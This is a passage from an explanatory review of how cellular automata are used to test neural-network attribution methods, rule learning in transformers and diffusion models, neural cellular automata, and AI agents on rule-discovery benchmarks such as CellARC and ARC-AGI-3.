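For the test of attribution methods, Lei and colleagues used all 256 elementary rules. For each rule they made 8,000 training images, 2,000 validation images (for choosing the best version of the network) and 2,000 test images, each 50 × 50 cells. They divided every automaton picture into quadrants and left only one intact:

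| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Intact | Rows shuffled |
| Bottom | Columns shuffled | Rows and columns shuffled |

They expected a good method to give the intact quadrant the most importance and the fully shuffled one the least. They also expected the quadrant with shuffled rows to score higher than the one with shuffled columns, because the rule updates a whole row at once. In a second version, the positions of the four treatments varied randomly between pictures. The networks classified both versions with close to 100% accuracy.

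Lei and colleagues then calculated each quadrant's share of the total importance, which would be 25% if a method scored at random. They divided the intact quadrant's share by the fully shuffled quadrant's share to get a signal-to-noise ratio.

With the quadrants in fixed positions, deconvolution failed on VGG19 and the other gradient methods passed, several with ratios of about 5. Only two methods passed on the retrained versions of GoogleNet and ResNet18. Occlusion, LIME and feature permutation all failed.

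All the ratios fell when the quadrants moved, but they fell less for fully retrained networks. On fine-tuned networks, only the intact quadrant now received more than its 25% share. Guided backpropagation did best, followed by saliency and input × gradient. Deconvolution's ratio was close to 1, so it gave the pattern about as much importance as the noise.

### Whether a low score means a bad method

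Lei and colleagues knew where the pattern was because they had put it there, but they did not measure which part of the picture each network relied on. If GoogleNet recognised some rules partly from the shuffled rows, a method that highlighted those rows would correctly show what the network used but still fail the test.

Lei and colleagues raised this possibility when the partly shuffled quadrants lost importance in the second version. Either the networks had stopped using those quadrants, or the methods were too insensitive to show that the networks still used them. They thought the first explanation more likely, given their results on shortcuts. But if the parts of an image a network uses can explain the low scores there, they might also explain some of the failures on GoogleNet and ResNet18.

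Even a fully shuffled quadrant can contain useful information. Rule 0 turns every cell to 0, so only the random top row has any 1s, about 25 of them. If Lei and colleagues shuffled these controls across the whole picture, as they did in the earlier experiments, each quadrant of a control would contain about six 1s. A network could then recognise rule 0 from its empty bottom right quadrant, which shuffling would not change. Rule 0 is an extreme case, but other rules also change the proportion of 1s from the top of the picture to the bottom.

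Comparing several methods on one network is safer than comparing one method across several networks. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produced different explanations for the same VGG19, so the quadrant the network uses cannot account for the difference. This makes deconvolution's failure one of the firmer results. The evidence that a method works on VGG19 but fails on GoogleNet is weaker, because the two networks may use different parts of the picture.

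Occlusion may have failed partly because of the pictures. The experiment with the central square had shown that a network can recognise an easy rule from a tiny part of a picture, so a patch covering only three of the 2,500 cells might hardly change the output, even if the network used nothing but the intact quadrant. Lei and colleagues' verdict that such methods are "utterly inadequate" seems too harsh. Covering a whole quadrant at a time would have been a fairer test and would also have shown which quadrant the network needed.

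Fine-tuned VGG19 also had a built-in bias toward features in the top left corner, where the intact quadrant always was in the first version. Some of the methods' success on that network may therefore have been due to location, and the lower ratios in the second version are consistent with this.

The preference might come from the size of the pictures. VGG19 halves an image's width and height five times, and if either is odd, it drops the last column or row. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Mind the Pad* that with a 127 × 127 image this repeatedly trims the bottom and right sides, so pixels there have less influence on the output. Without resizing, a 50 × 50 picture would shrink to 25, 12, 6, 3 and then 1 pixel per side, losing a row and a column at the steps from 25 to 12 and from 3 to 1. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the preference that Lei and colleagues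 saw.

### Tests on newer networks

Lei and colleagues doubted that automata could capture all the variety of real photographs, and noted that their pretrained networks had learned from colour photographs, which look very different from black-and-white grids. They also left out vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information from all of them. These models have since become standard, so the 2024 results for particular methods are mainly of historical interest.

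A method's performance also depends on the network when the images are real photographs. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer-type networks, using 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's late layers, the pixel fell inside the box 98% of the time on the convolutional network but only 55% on one of the transformers, lower than the 61% or so expected from a random point.

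It is easy to score well on the box test, as that last figure suggests. When Nishankar and colleagues used the object's exact outline instead, no method they scored placed more than 60% of its importance inside. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that promotes their own new method, reports that a fixed blob in the centre of the image gets a near-perfect score on the box test without using the image.

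Some methods also miss part of the information a transformer uses, which includes each patch's position as well as its contents. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that an established method had overlooked the contribution of position, and that maps based on position alone were about as good as that method's. A sharp map also doesn't mean that the answer is reliable. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that answer questions about images and found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. The attended patches did matter, since hiding the top 30% of them lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points.

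Tests that use an object's outline as the answer key have the same weakness as the quadrants, because a network may recognise a bird partly from the branches behind it. Domeniconi and colleagues addressed this by placing simple shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the correct answer. Four networks, including a transformer, reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have relied on the shapes. An explanation method that highlights the background is therefore wrong, but one that highlights a single corner of a triangle might be right, even though it would score low when compared with the whole triangle.

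Other researchers check a map by deleting the region it highlights and measuring how much the output changes. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* for a network that detects AI-generated photographs. Of 17 maps, 12 beat a random map on photographs that AI had partly edited, and eight did on fully generated ones. None did on an earlier version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, perhaps because a map has little to explain when the network barely reacts to the image.

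Perturbation methods performed best in that study, although they had failed on the automata. The deletion test may favour them, since occlusion, like the test, covers regions and measures the change.

High scores can also mislead. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of each did, and in a third, none did. The performance of the networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) when the watermark no longer helped tell the animals apart, so they had clearly been using it.

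Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including deconvolution and integrated gradients. In all three groups, the methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, gave similar results.

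A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network learned to use it as a cue. The maps may still have been right about what affected the output, since the watermark did affect networks that had never seen one. They scored 0.90 on ordinary images but 0.85 on the test set where most dogs had a watermark. The same concern applies to the automata, where a method might favour the intact quadrant because of how it looks. Running an edge detector on the quadrants, or the attribution methods on a network with random weights, would have helped to rule this out.

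Some newer tests measure what the network relies on instead of assuming it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes training 11 networks, each with a coloured block added to a different share of its training images, from 0% to 100%. Each class has its own block colour. Accuracy on images without the block shows how much each network still depends on the real content, and a good explanation method should give that content lower scores as this accuracy falls. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used a similar design with a planted patch. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the method's top-scoring pixels fell inside it.

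Planted blocks are easy to see and have a definite location, but real shortcuts may be hard to see and have no definite location. Kuturin and colleagues' strongest detector at first scored 0.9999 out of 1, largely because the real photographs and the generated ones were in different file formats. Its score fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated images to the same format as the real ones. Compression leaves traces across the whole image, so a heat map had no particular region to highlight. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) points to a related problem in medicine. Networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans using cues that people cannot see, so a person inspecting the map may not recognise the shortcut even when the map highlights the right place.

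## Neural networks trained to predict cellular automata

The networks in the previous section had to recognise pictures of cellular automata. Other researchers train networks to predict what an automaton will do next, which tests more directly whether a network can learn a rule. However, a network may predict well without having learned the full rule.

### Representing a rule and learning it

*Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2019) proves that a convolutional network can represent any cellular automaton. One layer of filters reads each cell's neighbourhood, and further layers convert the result into the cell's next state.

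The network can be tiny. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, wrote one by hand with 25 adjustable numbers. If N is the number of live neighbours and c is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, it calculates:

A = max(0, N + 0.1c − 3)

B = max(0, N + c − 2)

output = max(0, B − 10A)

A last step pushes the output close to 0 (dead) or 1 (live). The cases around the rule's thresholds come out correctly:

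| Cell now | Live neighbours | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Live | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Live | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Live | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 networks of this design from random starting values, and only about 5% learned the rule. Networks three times as wide succeeded more than half the time. To explain this, they used the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large networks learn well because they are likely to contain a small part that happened to start with good values. They suggested that the same difficulty might affect almost every use of machine learning.

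Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, found a simpler remedy. They replaced the activation function max(0, x) with a quadratic whose coefficients the network could learn, and all 128 of their minimal networks learned the rule. The original function never falls as x rises, but a cell in the Game of Life is live at the next step only if it has neither too few nor too many live neighbours. A quadratic can capture this. If N is the number of live neighbours, c is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, and x = N + c/2, then (x − 3)² is at most 1/4 for every cell that will be live and at least 1 for every cell that will be dead. The difficulty in predicting one step therefore came largely from a poor match between the network and the rule, which weakens the case for expecting the same difficulty in other tasks.

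Gilpin trained much larger networks, with twelve layers of 100 units, and they learned every rule in the study. Gilpin warned against treating their perfect test scores as evidence of generalisation. The training data contained all 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of a 3 × 3 block of two-state cells, so a network could pass by storing the output for each one. If a pattern had been missing from the training data, the network could not have inferred its output, because an arbitrary rule can assign any output to any pattern.

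### Why accuracy per cell misleads

Later work used transformers. *LifeGPT* (Berkovich and Buehler, 2024) trained one on the Game of Life. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports that the model learned from 10,000 boards and then predicted the next step perfectly for 109 of 110 new boards. *AutomataGPT* (Berkovich, David and Buehler, 2025) extended the approach to many rules, and *The Geometry of Logic* reports that its one-step accuracy on unseen rules was 98.5%.

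Predicting further ahead is harder. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) tested transformers on one-dimensional rules that were absent from their training data. The transformers predicted 96% of cells correctly in the next row, 80% in the second row ahead, and less than 75% in the third and fourth.

Guo and Liu's main test was long prediction. Their worlds are 8 × 8 grids whose edges wrap around. A network receives eight frames and predicts the next eight. Guo and Liu counted this multi-step prediction, called a rollout, as correct only if all 512 cells (64 in each of eight frames) were right. In the main test, the rule came from the half of the 262,144 rules that they had kept out of training, so the network had to infer it from the eight frames it received.

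A small error rate per cell can ruin many rollouts. If a network gets 99.9% of cells right and its errors are independent, the share of perfect rollouts is

0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60

so it fails two times in five. To complete 99% of rollouts, it would need to get about 99.998% of cells right.

Guo and Liu trained several standard networks, as well as versions of earlier designs, on their own data. These are averages over three training runs on unseen rules:

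| Network | Cells correct, one step ahead | Rollouts entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 96.3% | 18.9% |
| AutomataGPT design | 93.6% | 16.2% |
| Burtsev's design | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| LifeGPT design | 99.8% | 64.2% |

Accuracy per cell can even rank networks in the wrong order. Two of the three runs of Burtsev's design got about 98% of cells right, more than the convolutional network, but completed only 4% of rollouts. A network that ignored the observed frames would do about as well. The runs of the LifeGPT design completed 95%, 51% and 47% of rollouts, although their accuracy per cell differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. These networks were small versions of the originals, with about a million parameters for LifeGPT, so the results are weak evidence of how the originals would do.

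Errors are not independent in practice. With 96.3% accuracy per cell, independent errors would leave about four perfect rollouts in a billion, but almost one in five of the convolutional network's rollouts were perfect. Its mistakes must be concentrated in certain worlds, presumably because others quickly die out or stop changing. So although the calculation is a good reason to distrust per-cell accuracy, it poorly predicts how many rollouts will succeed.

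A network can also score highly without having learned the whole rule. In Guo and Liu's worlds, the two least-used of a rule's 18 entries each apply to about 0.2% of cells, so a network that was always wrong about one of them would still get 99.8% of cells right. Something close to this happened in one of their improved designs, where every imperfect run made most of its first errors on one of these two entries.

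The convolutional network that completed 18.9% of rollouts on unseen rules was perfect when Guo and Liu trained it on the Game of Life alone. It could learn to carry out one rule but not to work out a new rule from examples. They traced the failures of standard networks to three causes and found a small change that fixed each one.

### Keeping neighbours together

A transformer receives a grid as a list of cells, row by row and frame by frame, so it needs information about which cells are neighbours. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart two items are in the list. On an 8 × 8 grid, a cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is usually 65 places back. But for a cell in the first column, the left neighbour wraps around to the far end of the row, 57 places back. Distances along the list are not enough to determine which of the two applies to a given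 cell.

A small transformer completed only 39.1% of Game of Life rollouts when its position encoding did not treat rows and columns separately, and 95% of its errors fell on the 28 cells around the border. It completed 100% when Guo and Liu encoded rows and columns separately, without adding any parameters (adjustable numbers). They call this property spatial locality.

The repair was less reliable on unseen rules. It raised a four-layer transformer from 82.6% to 99.3%, but a two-layer one stayed below 18%. A transformer that learned a separate code for each position was also perfect on the Game of Life, so the repair wasn't the only solution.

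### Linking a situation to its outcome

A network predicting under an unknown rule has to use the observed frames as examples. Suppose a cell in the last frame is dead and has five live neighbours. The network needs to find an earlier dead cell with five live neighbours, check its state one frame later, and copy that state. The earlier cell's state and neighbour count are in one frame and its outcome is in the next, and standard networks often failed to learn to connect them. Five times as much training barely helped the convolutional network, which still completed only about 21% of rollouts.

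The repair, which Guo and Liu call temporal locality, puts each situation and its outcome together before the network searches for a match. They did this in several ways:

- They attached each cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood in the previous frame to that cell's entry in the transformer's list. This added 704 parameters and raised a two-layer transformer from 25.8% to 99.9%.
- They built a convolutional network around filters that cover two adjacent frames. It completed 99.7% of rollouts.
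- They stored each situation directly with the state that followed it. A specialised network of this kind was perfect with about 2,600 parameters, whereas their largest standard transformer, with 6.6 million, completed 52.7%.

These networks differ in other ways too, so the best evidence comes from a controlled comparison. Guo and Liu kept the design and number of parameters fixed and changed only which frames the network's memory could combine. Every version that combined two adjacent frames completed at least 99.8% of rollouts. With a single frame, the network completed 87.9% with learned positions and 15.6% without them.

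One network without the repair learned the method only partly. Its error rate was between 7% and 23%, depending on the training run, for situations that had occurred only once in the observed frames, and it made no errors for situations that had occurred 17 times or more. A program that looked up the rule would need only one example of each situation. This network seems to have blended the outcomes of similar situations, which works well for common situations but badly for rare ones.

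Perfect rollouts on unseen rules do not show how much a network has learned about the rules as a family. For their hardest level, Guo and Liu used rules in which live and dead cells with the same number of live neighbours always have opposite outcomes when that number is three or four. They withheld one of the two outcomes, so the network had to find the other and reverse it. Two networks that were perfect on ordinary unseen rules scored 42.2% and 71.5%, although their training had included examples of this kind. Both could search their memory only once, while versions that searched four times in succession reached 99.5%, one of them only after Guo and Liu gave the relevant cells more weight in training.

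### Settling each frame before using it

The third failure affected diffusion models, which usually refine all eight future frames together. Each frame depends on the one before, but the earlier frame is still changing while the model refines the later one. Guo and Liu's standard diffusion model completed 24.9% of rollouts on the Game of Life and none on unseen rules.

The repair, causal freezing, finishes one frame before starting the next. Without it, the deeper model whose score rose from 42.2% to 99.9% on the Game of Life got the first three frames right in every world and the fourth in 98.7% of worlds, but only 54.1% of its fifth frames were perfect.

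Freezing also helped on unseen rules. Without retraining, it raised the average share of perfect rollouts from 4.7% to 76.3% in two models designed for this task. In a version trained differently, the share rose only from 4.5% to 27.9%. When training also followed the order of the frames, the model reached 99.4%.

The trained weights must therefore have contained a good version of the update rule even when almost every rollout failed. A researcher who judged these models by their ordinary output would have concluded that they had not learned the rule, but might have found it by examining the weights.

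### Billiards and continuous systems

Guo and Liu argued that freezing barely helped with billiards because a freely moving ball, unlike the Game of Life, does not have to be followed step by step. Another version, in which balls that landed on the same cell destroyed each other, offers a further test of this explanation. In the 26 test worlds where the first collision came during the predicted frames, the model completed about 82% of rollouts without freezing and 100% with it. This fits the explanation, but 26 worlds is a small sample, and the errors may also have come from the model's limited view of the observed frames.

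Another result fits less well with the idea that the Game of Life has to be computed step by step. Guo and Liu let the model finish several frames at once whenever it was confident about them. If the idea were right, the Game of Life should have needed more rounds than billiards. It needed fewer (1.60 against 1.97 on average), and the model predicted it more accurately (99.8% against 95.2%). A deep network can apparently carry out several steps of the Game of Life in one pass. Burtsev's results also suggest this, since his transformers needed two layers to predict one step ahead, four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four.

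Guo and Liu also ran small exploratory experiments on continuous systems. On the Burgers equation, which describes a wave that steepens into a front as it travels, freezing reduced the error by about 6%, from 0.0702 to 0.0660. On a simpler wave that only drifts and spreads, freezing increased the error by about 6%. Both effects appeared in all three training runs but were tiny compared with the effect on the Game of Life.

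In the experiment on spatial locality, springs joined each of sixteen beads on a ring to its neighbours. Networks that could pass information only between the wrong beads had a much larger error (0.0579) than those with the true connections (0.0333). Networks that connected every pair of beads (0.0359) did almost as well as those with the true connections, so having the right connections mattered more than leaving out the others.

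These experiments do not show that the networks learned the laws of motion. Almost all the test systems had speeds, stiffnesses and other settings within the range used in training. A simulator that used the equations of motion but average settings was about as accurate as the networks on the simplest springs, and more accurate on everything else.

A repair that worked in one network did not always work in another, either. Storing each situation with the state that followed it gave perfect results in a transformer but only 49.0% in a diffusion model, where filters covering two frames gave 97.7%. The requirement to link situations to outcomes seems to apply across networks, rather than any one way of meeting it.

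### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows that a model can predict a system very accurately without understanding the law behind it. Their transformer predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. After training it further on forces, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. Under Newton's law, gravity is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

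Liu and colleagues found one likely cause, which resembles the transformer's trouble with the grid. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network each bin as a separate symbol, with no indication of which bins were close together. The network learned this only roughly, and the best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of about 0.86. A network with a distorted map of space can't accurately calculate distances, which it needs to calculate gravity. But the networks that Liu and colleagues trained on exact coordinates still favoured ellipses when they could use many past positions, so a better map was not enough on its own.

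The network could also predict its training data well without learning about forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse, and continuing the ellipse predicts its position as well as Newton's law does. Networks trained on Othello, a board game that interpretability researchers often use, showed a similar result. They often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the reconstructed board had the same set of legal moves as the real one, and they only had to predict legal moves.

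A network has fewer ways to predict the behavior of Guo and Liu's unseen rules without learning them. A rule's 18 entries are independent, so a network can predict a long and varied rollout correctly only if it has the correct entry for nearly every situation in it. Accurate prediction is strong evidence that a network has learned a rule when nothing simpler would predict equally well.

Even then, it doesn't reveal how the network finds the answer. Guo and Liu examined which past frames their networks relied on. Some relied mainly on the earlier matching situation, and others on the frame after it, which contained the outcome. Guo and Liu caution that these measurements do not establish the mechanism.

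### When the network is the rule

In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network replaces the rule table. Each cell holds a list of numbers, usually 16 or 17, four of which set its colour and transparency. The same network updates every cell using the cell's own numbers and its neighbours'. In a well-known example, researchers start with a single cell, run the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, compare the result with a picture of a gecko, and adjust the network until the cell reliably grows into the picture.

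Researchers already know the rule of such a world because they have the network, but they don't understand its behaviour, including its attractors (the states or cycles it settles into). Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) tried to map these attractors in *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*.

Stovold and colleagues' main example was a gecko that switches between green and blue when it receives a signal. Its designer had claimed that it returned to the same two states each time. The grid contains 60 × 60 × 17 = 61,200 numbers, so they trained a second network to compress each state of the grid into two numbers, which they plotted as a point. Late in training, the points formed a loop between green and blue.

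The loop could have been an illusion created by compressing the data, just as a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above. Stovold and colleagues therefore used persistent homology, a method that looks for holes in the uncompressed data. It joins points that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases the distance, and records which holes last longest. They found no large loop after 1,000 or 2,000 rounds of training, but one clear loop after 4,000 and 10,000, which supports the designer's claim.

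Stovold and colleagues also used the map to investigate a fault, in which a blue gecko grew back green after they erased its middle. They picked points across the map, reconstructed a full grid from each, ran the automaton for a few steps and plotted where it went. States in the upper part of the map moved towards green and those in the lower part towards blue, so the damage had probably pushed the gecko into the upper part. A stronger test would be to damage geckos in many different ways and check whether their positions on the map predict the colour each time.

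The states of individual cells were much harder to interpret, forming many clumps with no obvious meaning. Stovold and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability method that describes each state using a few features from a large set. They trained it only on single cells, but when they averaged its features over all the living cells in a frame, the green and blue loop reappeared.

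The same method revealed little about two other automata. For one that produced a woven texture, it returned the 12 numbers each cell already held, and for a more complex one it found only two features, both related to colour. Persistent homology was also hard to apply to the texture, because the software could handle only a small sample of the recording's nearly nine million cell states. A sample from the whole picture showed no clear structure, but a denser one from a 20 × 20 window showed at least two loops and a hollow, which suggests a doughnut shape.

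Another approach is to make the learned rule easier to inspect. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) builds the update network from logic gates and uses the Game of Life as its first test. The network for that test has 2,415 gates, so a reader would still have to simplify it considerably to recognise the Game of Life's rule.

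## AI agents that work out the rules of simulated worlds

An AI system can also be the analyst, watching an unfamiliar world or experimenting on it to find out how it works. Some tests require the system to write down the rule. Others only check whether the system, like the networks in the previous section, can predict or act as though it knew the rule.

### A program that writes theories

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) tests a program that turns a short series of observations into an explicit theory. The theory lists the objects in the world, their starting states, the rules by which they change, and constraints on which facts can be true together. The program searches for the smallest theory that reproduces every observation and forms a connected whole. For example, a chain of relations must link every object to every other.

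For elementary cellular automata, Evans and colleagues used a ring of 11 cells, ran all 256 rules from the same starting row, and hid the last row of each run. They gave the engine the state of each cell but not which cells were neighbours, so it had to work out the layout as well as the rule. Its theory for rule 110 had two rules:

- A dead cell becomes live if the cell on its right is live.
- A live cell dies if both of its neighbours are also live.

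The engine leaves everything else unchanged, so these two lines are equivalent to all eight entries in rule 110's table. They turn the row 00010110 from the first section into 00111110, as the table did.

A prediction counted only if all 11 cells were right, which a random guess has a 1 in 2,048 chance of achieving. Evans and colleagues required exact answers because these worlds have no noise or chance, so a simplest correct theory exists. They wanted to test whether the engine had found that theory or had only come close "while misunderstanding the underlying dynamics". The engine predicted 249 of the 256 hidden rows correctly (97.3%). In the other seven cases, its theory fitted everything it had seen but predicted the hidden row incorrectly.

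Exact prediction does not prove that the engine recovered the rule. Every run started with a single live cell, and 16 of the 256 rules kill that cell, leaving the ring empty from then on. These rules differ only in how they treat neighbourhoods with two or three live cells, which never occur in these runs. The engine therefore received identical data for all 16 and could predict the last row without being able to tell which rule had produced the data.

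More data would not always help to choose between theories. Evans and colleagues give an example with two sensors that switch on and off in a repeating pattern, which three theories explain equally well. In one, each sensor independently cycles through three internal states. In another, on and off signals travel around a ring of three cells, one of which is unseen. In the third, the sensors move across black and white cells. The engine selects the ring theory because it is the shortest, but all three predict the same readings forever. Someone who could switch one sensor off and see whether the other changed could rule out at least one of them.

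The engine also had difficulty finding larger theories. It predicted 22 of 30 drum rhythms and nursery tunes correctly, but found no theory for the other eight within its memory limit and four-hour time limit. These inputs were only about 40% longer than the automaton runs, but their theories were much larger, with one rhythm requiring 16 rules.

### CellARC's puzzles

CellARC, the set of automaton puzzles that Lžičař published in November 2025, gives neural networks, including large language models, a similar problem. Each puzzle has five worked examples, each showing a row of coloured cells and the same row one to three steps later. The solver then gets a sixth row and has to produce its later state. The hidden rule uses two to six colours, and a cell's next colour depends on cells up to three away on either side. If the rule covers r cells on each side and the gap is t steps, each answer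 cell depends on 2rt + 1 cells of the starting row, or 3 to 19 cells in these puzzles.

The examples rarely show the whole rule. Lžičař's program measures coverage, the share of neighbourhoods in the sixth row that also appear in the examples. The paper gives conflicting figures. It reports coverage of at least 50% for every released puzzle in one place, but about 37% for ordinary puzzles and 20% for the hardest in another. The difference matters because nobody can infer the missing entries of an arbitrary rule, as Gilpin pointed out. But many of CellARC's rules have a structure that helps. If a rule depends only on the sum of the colours in a neighbourhood, one example gives the result for every neighbourhood with the same sum.

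Lžičař grades answers by the percentage of cells that are correct:

| Solver | Puzzles of each kind | Ordinary puzzles | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 100 | 62.3 | 48.1 |
| Small transformer | 100 | 61.2 | 28.1 |
| Small transformer | 1,000 | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| Lookup table built from the examples | 1,000 | 52.5 | 29.8 |
| Always the most common colour | 1,000 | 50.4 | 28.2 |
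| Random colours | 1,000 | 29.7 | 17.6 |

A solver that fills the whole row with the most common colour gets half the cells right on ordinary puzzles without learning anything about the rule. This again shows the weakness of per-cell accuracy. The same solver would have scored almost zero under Evans and colleagues' method.

GPT-5's lead of about one point on ordinary puzzles is too small to mean much, since the transformer's own scores differ by three or four points between the small and large sets. Its 20-point lead on the hardest puzzles is more convincing. The transformer also learned a code for each puzzle during training, an advantage GPT-5 lacked. When it had to rely on the examples in its input, as GPT-5 did, it scored 51.0% and 28.3%, almost the same as always choosing the most common colour.

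The GPT-5 in the table dates from August 2025, so its scores are a baseline for that year and don't show how well current models would do. Progress on similar puzzles has been fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year.

### Agents that run experiments

CellARC gives the solver five examples, and the solver cannot request more. In other benchmarks, the agent chooses what to observe, so they also test whether it can design a useful experiment.

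FIND, which Sarah Schwettmann, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the simplest of these. The agent has to work out a hidden function, a procedure that turns an input into an output. Some functions work on numbers, some on text, and some imitate units in a neural network that respond to a particular concept. The researchers built each function, so they know how it works. The agent can submit any input and see the output. It then describes the function in words and, for numbers and text, also in code. The benchmark runs the code on new inputs and compares the results with the true outputs. For the concept functions, a language model judges whether the description matches the function's behavior.

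The language models of 2023 could form, test and revise a hypothesis, but they tended to capture a function's general behaviour and overlook local exceptions, which a small sample of inputs can easily miss. If a function follows a straight line except in one stretch covering 5% of its range, twenty random inputs would all miss that stretch about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and an agent that had already hypothesised a straight line would have no reason to keep looking.

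DiscoveryWorld, which Peter Jansen, Marc-Alexandre Côté and colleagues released in 2024, is a simulated world with 120 tasks on eight scientific topics, such as finding out why settlers on an imaginary planet fall ill. The agent walks around, picks up objects, uses instruments and talks to characters. The designers wrote the cause into the simulation, so they know the right answer. They grade the agent on whether it completed the task, whether it took the steps a sound investigation needs, and whether it can state the explanation. Asking for the explanation would show if an agent had cured the settlers just by trying everything. The agents available in 2024 struggled with most of the tasks.

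NewtonBench (Tianshi Zheng, Kelvin Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known laws of physics so that an agent can't do well just by recalling laws from textbooks. For instance, it changes how quickly a force weakens with distance. It has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. The agent sets the conditions of an experiment, receives simulated measurements, and proposes a formula. In the harder tasks, the law is one part of a larger system, and the agent has to infer it from indirect measurements. The formula is graded on whether it has the same mathematical form as the hidden law and how closely its predictions match those of the hidden law.

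The models tested in 2025 could often recover a simple law, but they did much worse as the surrounding system became more complicated. Even slight measurement noise reduced their performance. Letting the agents run code helped weaker models but sometimes made stronger ones do worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that fitted only roughly.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

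ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and its goal, and plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. The harness passes the model each observation, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines what the model remembers. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's figures as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

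Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model, and the two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compresses the record when it gets long.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

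| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Extra effort made almost no difference with the adapted harness, but with the standard one it raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions. The most likely explanation is that the model could work out the games at every level of effort, but with the standard harness it lost much of what it had learned between requests, and more careful reasoning made up for some of the loss. The standard harness partly hid the model's ability, as the usual procedure did with Guo and Liu's diffusion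 models before causal freezing.

The 62.7% score with the standard harness and the 99.9% score with the adapted one both measure the model combined with a kind of memory, so neither is the score of the model alone. ARC Prize's description of the adapted harness mentions only memory, and nothing about how to play the games. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore draws a stronger conclusion than the scores support.

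The higher score is better evidence of whether any available system can solve these games. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all work under the same conditions. Scores on it also still had room to rise between September and November, when the adapted score could rise by only 0.1 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 99.9%. A single score is hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the harness.

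Systems other than large commercial models can also do well. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source program that runs offline. The competition's conditions differed from those of the standard harness, so this result does not show that the program is better than GPT-6.2 Astra on that harness.

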